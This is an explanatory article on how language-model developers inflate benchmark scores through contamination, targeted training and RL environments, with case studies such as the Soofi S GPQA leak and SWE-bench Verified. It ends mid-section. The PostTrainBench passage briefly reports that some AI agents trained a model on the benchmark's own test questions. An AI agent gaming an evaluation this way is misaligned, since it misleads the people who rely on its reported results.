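# Benchmark gaming by large language model developers, and whether it is evidence of progress toward AGI

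## What is a benchmark, and what counts as gaming one?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, announce new models with benchmark scores, and customers, journalists and governments read rising scores as a sign that AI is becoming more capable. Higher scores often do reflect greater capability, but benchmark gaming also raises them. Benchmark gaming means actions that raise a model's score or rank by more than they raise the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The size of that excess matters to anyone who buys or regulates a model, and to anyone judging how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that roughly means AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work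 people do.

### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a common definition of a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. The dataset contains the questions and the answers that count as correct, and the metric turns a model's responses into a number. In a multiple-choice exam, the metric is the percentage of correct answers. In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, each task is a bug report from a real software project, and the scoring program runs tests on the model's repair. Some rankings have no answer key. On LM Arena, for example, visitors see two anonymous responses and vote for the one they prefer. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score or by votes.

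Publishing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders find faulty ones and repeat the test, but it also puts the questions on the web, where developers collect training data. A private test set, which its makers keep from the public and as far as possible from developers, avoids this, but outsiders have less reason to trust it because they cannot inspect the questions. Good questions are also expensive. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) estimates that a hypothetical coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours to write, would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of the tasks. Heiner works for Surge, a company that sells data to AI developers and so gains when people pay for careful tasks. Still, costs near that size would help explain why benchmark makers fall back on public material and small samples.

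A score can be misleading even when nobody has gamed it. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and many AI benchmarks have low construct validity. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no justification or evidence of validity. Low validity is a different fault from gaming, but it makes gaming easier because developers have more ways to raise the score without improving the ability.

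### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage. Later training shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Developers train it on examples of good responses and adjust it toward answers that people rate highly. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces whatever led to success.

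Pre-training text is too large for anyone to read in full, so questions and answers from a public benchmark can slip in unnoticed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks that, like many benchmark tasks, consist of a problem and an automatic checker, so a developer who wants a higher score can train on thousands of problems that closely resemble the test.

### Defining gaming by its effect

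*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark gaming as strategic actions that aim to improve a model's leaderboard position, so its definition requires an intent to win but not to deceive. This suits the study, which models a leaderboard as an election, each dataset as a voter, and training on a dataset as a bribe. By the paper's calculation, the median model on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks, would have to train on 13 of them to reach the top if the leaderboard averages scores, and on 22 if it ranks models by how often they beat their rivals.

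Asking about a developer's intent, though, doesn't help someone interpret a score. Intent is rarely visible, because leading developers keep their training data secret. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and then used a FrontierMath result to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders could not tell from the score whether OpenAI had kept to it. Intent also doesn't change how wrong a score is. A customer who relies on a score that is eight points too high is equally misled whether the developer cheated or just failed to filter some web pages.

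Defining gaming by its effect may seem odd, because an innocent leak then counts as gaming and a cynical campaign to top a leaderboard does not, provided that it makes the model correspondingly better. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) illustrates the second case. It scores AI code-review tools by whether programmers act on their suggestions, so the most sophisticated way to game it would be to make the suggestions worth acting on. No metric could distinguish that from honest improvement, and the effect definition treats the two as the same. Gaming also becomes a matter of degree under this definition, since one action can raise both the score and the ability by different amounts.

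Practices that fit the definition range from fraud to routine engineering. At the fraudulent end, a developer deliberately trains on the test questions and their answers. The same material can also leak into the training data by accident. Heiner points out that training data includes so much text that keeping public benchmarks out takes active effort. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions, answers or close paraphrases in training data, however they got there.

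In benchmark-targeted training, the developer studies what the benchmark tests and trains the model on tasks made to resemble it, which requires no leaked questions. Branford and Kraft report a widespread suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, with effects similar to memorisation. The mildest practice is ordinary tuning, in which a team tries many training settings, checks each on the same benchmark and keeps what scores best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result adaptive overfitting, in which information about the benchmark leaks into the model through the team's decisions even if no question enters the training data.

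Developers are steadily less to blame along this range, but their scores are not necessarily less inflated. A few leaked answers may raise a score less than months of training on similar tasks. Developers can also raise a score without any training, such as by testing several versions of a model and publicising the best results, a practice that became notorious with Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.

### Goodhart's law

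The general principle behind benchmark gaming is older than language models. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

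As a slogan the law hides several distinct mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, and the simplest involves no misconduct whatever. Suppose that a measured score M equals true ability G plus random noise. Whoever picks the candidate with the highest M picks partly for ability and partly for luck. If both are normally distributed, the expected true advantage of the winner is its measured advantage multiplied by

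var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

If the true abilities of a developer's candidate models have a standard deviation of three points and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of two, true ability accounts for 9/13 of the variance in scores. A candidate that scores ten points above average is then probably only about seven points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable for any imperfect measure.

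Their other mechanisms also have counterparts in AI testing. In extremal Goodhart, score and ability are linked among ordinary models but not among models with extreme scores. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score without changing the ability, as a teacher does by altering marks or a developer does by training on the answers. Adversarial Goodhart arises when the people being measured have their own aims, such as selling the model.

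The longest record of the law at work comes from schools. In Education Week (2008), the testing researcher Daniel Koretz compared an achievement test to a political poll, because both sample a small part of a large domain. This does little harm when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled part and neglect the rest, and scores then inflate even if every question on the test is good. A benchmark is also a sample. For example, one may use a few hundred bug reports to represent software engineering, and a developer can improve its model on those reports without improving it equally at software engineering as a whole.

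The stakes in AI are high. Branford and Kraft list downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for winning benchmark contests, and Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. Heiner plausibly argues that popularity stands in for validity because judging a benchmark's methods takes time and expertise, while recognising a famous leaderboard takes neither. Even the computer scientists in the study *The Trust Paradox* (2026), who distrusted leaderboards, still used them as rough filters because there were too many models to try. Investors give developers a further motive, since AI companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress and a chart of rising scores is a convenient way to show it.

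*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that once developers optimise for a benchmark, the score increasingly measures the optimisation, and that even without such optimisation, a high score on a fixed test cannot show that a model will cope when the problems change. This is correct about a single score taken alone, but further testing can settle whether the model would cope.

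### Three questions to ask of a gain

Education researchers faced the same problem a generation ago. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argued that the traditional ways of validating a test were inadequate for judging gains made under pressure, and proposed a framework for telling meaningful gains from inflated ones. One practical method is to check whether the gain also appears on a different test. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues) compared soaring scores on Texas's own high-stakes test with the state's results on a separate national test. Texan fourth-graders had improved in mathematics by significantly more than pupils nationally, but by less than the state test implied, so only part of the gain was real.

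For language models, the comparison has three parts: whether a gain holds on new questions of the same kind, on different tests of the same ability, and in work outside tests.

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its new model, Larch 2, scores 70% on a mathematics benchmark where its predecessor, Larch 1, scored 60%. A tester writes new questions to the same specification and gives them to both models. The tester needs results from both because the new questions may be harder or easier than the originals. If Larch 1 scores 60% and Larch 2 scores 61%, the gain has shrunk from ten points to one, and the most likely explanation is that Larch 2's training data included the original questions or their answers.

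Suppose instead that Larch 2 keeps its ten-point lead on the new questions but leads by only one point on mathematics tests with other formats and topics. It has then learned a real but narrow skill, which is answering the type of question in this benchmark. Benchmark-targeted training would produce this pattern.

The result is harder to interpret if Larch 2 keeps its lead on other tests but engineers who switch to it get no more calculations right and finish no sooner. The tests may leave out something the job requires, such as coping with incomplete data. Or mathematics may never have been what slowed the engineers down, in which case a better model could not have helped. There is good reason to call the gain general only if it appears on the benchmark, on other tests and in the engineers' work, and then it hardly matters how closely the developer was watching the benchmark.

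Actual results mostly fall between these patterns. For example, six of the ten points might remain on new questions and three on other tests. Points on different tests are not directly comparable, so these figures show the pattern of the loss better than its exact size. Chance can also distort the result. With 100 new questions, the standard error of the difference between the two Larch models is nearly seven points, assuming their results are independent, so a ten-point gain could appear to halve through bad luck. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about two points.

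### What AGI means

A gain that passes all three checks is progress at something, but whether it is progress toward AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions by whether the system must be able to do tasks or to learn them.

The best-known definition of AGI based on what a system can do is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic, so the measure to watch is the share of jobs that AI can take over. (The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).) *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its definition on human psychology instead. It requires an AI to match the versatility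 and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the economic definition because developers with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any task they choose, which masks how well it generalises. Tests built on this idea can have the same problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reported new forms of contamination, in which models' performance depended on how well their knowledge covered the domain of the puzzles.

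The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI had already reached AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It assesses the claim under several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance. It did not support the claim under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and the evidence is now old, so the verdicts carry little weight today, but the disagreement among the definitions does not depend on them.

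Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would drop the term AGI, partly because definitions based on what a system can do lead to an endlessly growing list of benchmarks. A usable compromise is to define AGI as AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, including learning new kinds of work. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of simulated accounting tasks until it can do an accountant's job. On the economic definition, that is a step toward AGI, and a developer might take the remaining steps one occupation at a time. On Chollet's definition, the model has gained a skill through extensive training, which counts as progress toward AGI only if the model then needs less training to learn the next occupation.

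## What happens when test questions get into training?

Contamination lets a model recall answers instead of working them out. Test material can reach training data in several ways. Web pages reprint test questions, and public code repositories contain solutions to programming tasks. Developers generate practice material that turns out to paraphrase a test. A company that pays for a benchmark may get to see the problems. A developer that hosts its own model can record the questions an outside evaluator sends to it.

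### How much a leak raises a score

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's questions has leaked. The model's accuracy is a on questions it has not seen and r on the leaked ones. Its observed score is then

(1 − c)a + cr.

If a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly (a = 0.60), 20% of the test questions were in its training data (c = 0.20), and it answers 95% of those correctly (r = 0.95), its score is 0.48 + 0.19 = 0.67. The inflation is c(r − a), or seven points.

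The same leak raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. If c and r stay the same, a model that would score 30% without the leak scores 43%, while one that would score 90% scores 91%. A leak that reaches every developer therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. When only one model has trained on the answers, the leak can also create most of an apparent advance. If a model with no leaked answers scores 60%, and its successor would score 62% without the leak but trained on a fifth of the answers, the successor scores nearly 69%. The developer can then report a gain of almost nine points when the real gain is two.

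The score alone doesn't show whether a model remembers a few leaked questions perfectly or many weakly. A model that has seen 70% of the questions and gets 70% of those right also scores 67%. A tester who knows which questions leaked can estimate a from the others, but only if the two groups are equally hard. They may not be, because writers probably quote some kinds of question more often than others. Treating r as a single number is also a simplification. A model that saw a question and its answer many times will usually do better on it than a model that saw them once, and a question that leaked without its answer may help very little.

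### Reprinted questions

Once a benchmark is public, copies of it spread. Benchmark makers try to track them by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string before training. If a finished model can produce the string from memory, its training data included a document that contained it. The method fails when someone copies questions into a blog post without the string.

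In a 2025 online discussion, a Google DeepMind employee said that the company took cheating very seriously and had several defences against leaks, but that papers, blog posts and analyses sometimes include benchmark examples without marking them. Staff looked for such passages but could not be sure of finding them all, so the employee said some benchmarks might well be contaminated. The employee did not work on pre-training, but had investigated a year earlier, after outsiders alleged contamination because of a canary string. The employee had read the internal documents on prevention and questioned the lead engineer.

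This comes from an employee defending the company, and outsiders can't check it. It is more credible because the employee also makes concessions, including that the company worked to raise its scores on notable benchmarks and had probably overfitted to some of them. Fraud at a large lab would also require many people to keep quiet, while test questions can leak into training by accident if a filter misses them.

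### How developers and testers look for leaks

A developer can search its training data for text that matches the benchmark. The usual method splits each test question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and flags any training document that contains one. For example, a search for runs of 13 words would find any page that reprints this question in full: "A 2 kg block slides down a frictionless ramp 5 metres high. How fast is it moving at the bottom?"

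The same search would miss this version: "Ignoring friction, find the final speed of a 2 kg object that descends a slope whose top is 5 metres above its base." The answer is still about 9.9 metres per second, but the two versions share no more than three consecutive words. A search for three-word runs would find the paraphrase, but also every other document containing "a 2 kg". Translating the question into German would leave even less to match. Developers can instead use software that compares meanings, but it also flags different exercises on the same topic, so someone has to decide which ones count as copies.

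Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they test the model. They can make a small change to a question's wording that changes the answer. If the ramp is now 20 metres high, the block reaches about 19.8 metres per second, and a model that still answers 9.9 has probably recalled the original. A single mistake proves little, because models also misread questions, so careful testers alter many questions and give them to several models. Testers can also write an entirely new set of questions. GSM1k is one such set for school mathematics.

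Another method is to ask the model for text that it could hardly produce unless it had been trained on the test or its source, such as the second half of a question or the official solution. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the model was trained on that text. The absence of a match does little to rule this out, because training on a question can help a model answer it even if the model can't recite the question.

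### Rephrased questions in an open model

Soofi S, an open German-English model released in July 2026, shows how easily a paraphrased test can get into training data unnoticed. A consortium of German research institutes and companies built it with government funding. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the team wanted to include rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, using only the portions meant for training. But GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, has no training portion. Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels the entire test set "train" by default. The team's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions, rephrased in English and machine-translated into German.

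The team tracked benchmark scores during training and saw nothing odd. In the phase that included the leaked questions, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Other scores rose by similar amounts, with gains of 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. The whole collection of rephrased questions made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase.

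In the formula, c was close to 1 because the model had trained on the entire test, so the score was roughly r, only about 0.43. The questions had been rephrased and mixed into a vast pool of other text, and the model's recall was far below the near-perfect level people tend to expect from a leaked test.

The team did not train a second model without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how much of the 11-point rise would have happened anyway. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a rough idea. Before the discovery, Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It led by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Much of the GPQA lead therefore probably came from the leaked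 questions. This isn't certain, because Soofi S also led by 15 points or more on some mathematics tests for which nobody has found a leak.

People outside the consortium found the questions soon after the release by reading the published training data. The developers confirmed the error and said they regretted it. They then checked their other sources and found that three more benchmarks had leaked in the same way, though they had not reported scores on those. They removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison and released a corrected dataset. Their software now checks each source against a list based on the benchmarks' original publications. They also added an n-gram search, which should catch a copied test but would probably have missed the GPQA questions.

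Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the partners, argued that the episode showed the value of openness, The Decoder reported. He has a good case, because a closed developer could have made the same mistake and advertised the 43.4%, and outsiders would have had no data to search. The consortium also pointed to a separate evaluation on withheld questions, which it said confirmed the model's results. Ellamind, the company that ran the evaluation, belongs to the consortium, so an independent test would be more convincing.

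### Solutions in public code

If a programming benchmark draws on public software, a developer could remove every copy of the benchmark from its training data and still train on the answers. SWE-bench, for example, consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are in the same repositories that developers use to teach models to program.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. It became the standard test of programming ability, and model announcements routinely featured it. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended that other developers stop too.

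OpenAI had first become suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only" in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, although the task description doesn't ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if all 31 successes depended on leaked knowledge, the leak added about six points to the score.

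OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For every task, it had GPT-5 try to get the tested model to reproduce as much as it could. GPT-5 was given the official fix and up to 15 turns to vary its approach, and for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers, from a task's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the fix from only a fragment of a description. All three models had evidently been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the results don't give a value for c.

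Flaws in the benchmark made this knowledge more valuable. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, as follows:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of implementation that a correct repair does not need | 35.5% |
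| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one faulty task, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a working repair fails unless its author happens to choose the same name. A model that has seen the official fix can supply that name. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model without leaked knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

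Retiring the benchmark was sensible with so little room left. OpenAI also concluded that gains on it no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. Its evidence doesn't quite establish that, because OpenAI never measured how much of any model's gain came from recall. Some of the leaked knowledge is also useful. A programmer working with Django benefits from a model that has read the release notes, even though that knowledge makes the score a poor guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar project.

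OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The page where the research group Epoch AI publishes its own SWE-bench Verified results now carries the label "Flawed".

Private code can also leak into training data. Cursor, the maker of an AI-assisted code editor, trained the model Grok 4.5 jointly with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house test. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. However, Cursor's product page for Grok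 4.5 lists CursorBench in its results chart, so a buyer could see the score without the warning.

The overlap may extend beyond the snapshot. The tasks in CursorBench come from real sessions in Cursor's editor, according to Epoch AI, and Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with code and AI agents. Cursor has not said that any test sessions were in that data. Even if none were, Grok 4.5 was trained extensively on the kind of work in the test, unlike most of its rivals. Cursor reported the score of a later model, Grok 4.7, on a revised version of the test.

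### A funder with access to the problems

Test questions kept off the web can still be read by a developer who has permission to see them. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, which Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to build, and had access to problems in it. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organizations also agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Until then, people who took FrontierMath for an independent test could not have known that one of the developers being tested had funded it.

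Because of this secrecy, and because OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This overstates the case, since they present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and a company can fund a test without corrupting it. But a developer that keeps such a promise still has an advantage over its rivals, because it can read the problems and learn what to practise. Public disclosure from the start, a written contract and a reserve of problems that OpenAI never saw would have removed most of the doubt about the o3 result.

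### Questions captured during an evaluation

Running a test can also reveal its questions to the model's developer. When a model is available only through its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send every question there, and the developer can record them. In October 2026, this possibility led to an accusation against the Chinese company MiniMax.

The accusation concerns AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The original version had about 6,000 questions, of which only 600 were public. TecnoAndroid reported that a commentator using the name Binkg asked on October 19 how MiniMax's new model, M3.1 Flash, had suddenly become so good at the test. Binkg suspected that MiniMax had recorded the questions when Artificial Analysis tested the previous model, M3, and had then trained the new model on them. The dates make this possible. MiniMax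 opened M3 to users on June 1, and Artificial Analysis published its results on June 4, but MiniMax did not release the weights, which others needed to run the model on their own machines, until June 12.

As evidence, Binkg changed a published test question slightly so that its correct answer was different. Every other model reportedly answered the new version correctly, while M3.1 Flash gave the answer to the original. If the report is accurate, the model had probably trained on that question. But the question was one of the 600 public ones, which any developer could have found on the web, so the experiment doesn't show whether MiniMax recorded the private ones. It also appears to have involved only one question.

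The improvement is somewhat suspicious. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience correlates strongly with model size, yet M3.1 Flash is no larger than M3, according to the French article *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax*. A more innocent explanation is that M3.1 Flash may have attempted more questions. M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions and answered 15.0% of all questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so about half the answers it gave were right. A successor with the same knowledge that attempted more questions would get more of them right, and more of them wrong. The French article's headline mentions a high rate of hallucination, meaning false answers where the model should have admitted that it did not know.

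A leak of this one test could not explain the new model's overall gain either. M3.1 Flash scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, 13 points more than M3. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in the current index, so even a 30-point improvement on the test would add only 4.5 points. For leaks to explain the rest of the rise, MiniMax would have had to capture and train on other tests too.

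MiniMax has publicly described how it handles prompts, but in response to a different complaint. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported that someone had opened secret web links its researchers had placed in requests to AI services, and a Dragos researcher later named MiniMax as the company that had received them. MiniMax said its security system had collected and stored links from messages to its models but that it had not kept full conversations, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. If this was also true in June, MiniMax did not record the AA-Omniscience questions. But the statement confirms that its systems extracted and stored parts of users' prompts, so the route Binkg described is technically realistic.

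Comparing scores on old and new questions would test the accusation better than the altered question or the company's statement does. Artificial Analysis has revised AA-Omniscience, dropping the 600 published questions and adding new ones. The case against MiniMax would be strong if M3.1 Flash did much better on the unpublished questions that M3 had faced in June than on equally difficult ones written later, and rival models did not. Evaluators could also wait for the weights and run the test on their own machines. That would have delayed M3's results by about eight days, but it is impossible for models whose developers never release the weights.

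## How can a model be trained toward a benchmark without seeing its questions?

In benchmark-targeted training, developers train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's, so a search for copied questions finds nothing. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* calls the practice "not necessarily cheating", and warns that the model may do well on the benchmark and similar problems but fail at the broader range of tasks people expect it to handle.

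### From a target to a higher score

The developer picks a benchmark, tests its current model on it and studies the failures. It then obtains tasks that call for the same abilities, each with an expert's answer or an automatic checker, and trains the model on them. The developer repeats the test and chooses the next tasks based on what the model still gets wrong.

For programming benchmarks, developers can produce similar tasks in bulk. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe how the makers of the SWE-rebench benchmark did this, and expect that AI labs use similar methods. The team started with about 450,000 code changes that programmers had proposed in 30,000 public projects. It kept changes that solved a well-described problem, included tests and became part of the project. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and software ran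 the tests before and after the programmers' fix. The team kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the starting number, each with the same parts as a SWE-bench task.

A developer that runs out of real bugs can create new ones. In a method called SWE-smith, a language model introduces subtle errors into working code, or a program makes mechanical changes such as removing a loop. Only bugs that break at least one test are kept. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public projects to train its V3.2 model. In subjects without a similar archive of tasks, people have to write the examples. According to TechTalks, AI companies reportedly pay experts huge sums to write examples for particular benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult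 academic questions.

The tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

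Careful developers check the finished collection against the benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for agents that use a computer's command line with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check guards against contamination, but it doesn't aim to remove tasks that exercise the same skill. A new task about repairing a misconfigured server would probably pass, even if the benchmark includes repairing a different one.

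Targeted training can raise some scores very quickly. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an AI agent a small base model, which has only been pre-trained, and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise the model's score on a target benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, far below the 51.1% for the finished versions released by the models' own developers. But on BFCL, which tests whether a model can issue correct commands to other software, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's finished version. Some agents, however, trained on the test questions themselves.

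*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results from the same benchmark for another small model, Qwen3-4B. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's BFCL score from zero to 93.5%, compared with 84% for the official version. On ArenaHard, which judges answers to open-ended requests, the model it trained scored only 13.6%, compared with 49.2% for the official version. Ten hours was enough to teach the model to issue commands in a fixed format, but far too little to teach it to answer open-ended requests well. Agents train the base model for one benchmark at a time, so these figures don't show whether the model trained for BFCL became worse at anything else.

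### RL environments and the companies that build them

Much of the practice material now consists of RL environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a shopping site, a spreadsheet program or a software project. The environment determines what the model can do, such as clicking, typing or running code, and what happens as a result. Each task has a prompt that sets a goal and a grader that scores the outcome.

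ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint and might hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good slide deck. The model then makes one deck after another, and a grader scores each against the rubric. According to Barber and Denain, one copy of an office program can support hundreds of different tasks.

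By January 2026, more than 35 companies had sprung up to sell environments, Kourabi and Patel found. Established data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, which used to provide mainly human-labelled data, sell them too. Mercor is also acquiring the environment specialist Deeptune, according to Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*. AI developers build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. The prices that Barber and Denain collected vary widely:

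| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

A customer that wants sole use of an environment pays four to five times as much.

Estimates of total spending differ greatly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave it below $500 million. Both figures may be right, since the first is for a plan under discussion and the second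 is for contracts already signed. Wing VC also invests in the field. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, that it took part in that funding round for Bespoke Labs, which makes environments.

More recently, ChinaTalk estimated American companies' sales of training data to Chinese labs, including environments, at roughly half a billion dollars. Chetan Rane, an executive at Scale AI, another data supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Developers still spend far more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

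Only part of this money pays for benchmark-targeted training. Much of the growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which developers want their products to do regardless of benchmarks. But training for products and training for benchmarks overlap. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the people who create widely used benchmarks are probably also the best at creating training tasks.

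### Giving every model the same practice

When one model beats another, outsiders usually can't tell how much of the lead comes from practice on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) couldn't remove the practice that some models had already had, so in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* they gave all the models the same practice and measured how much of the lead remained.

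The term "training on the test task" covers any use of knowledge about a test during training. This includes adding questions and answers to the pre-training data, and choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers who introduced the term consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they object that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

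The study compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It used two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

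A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

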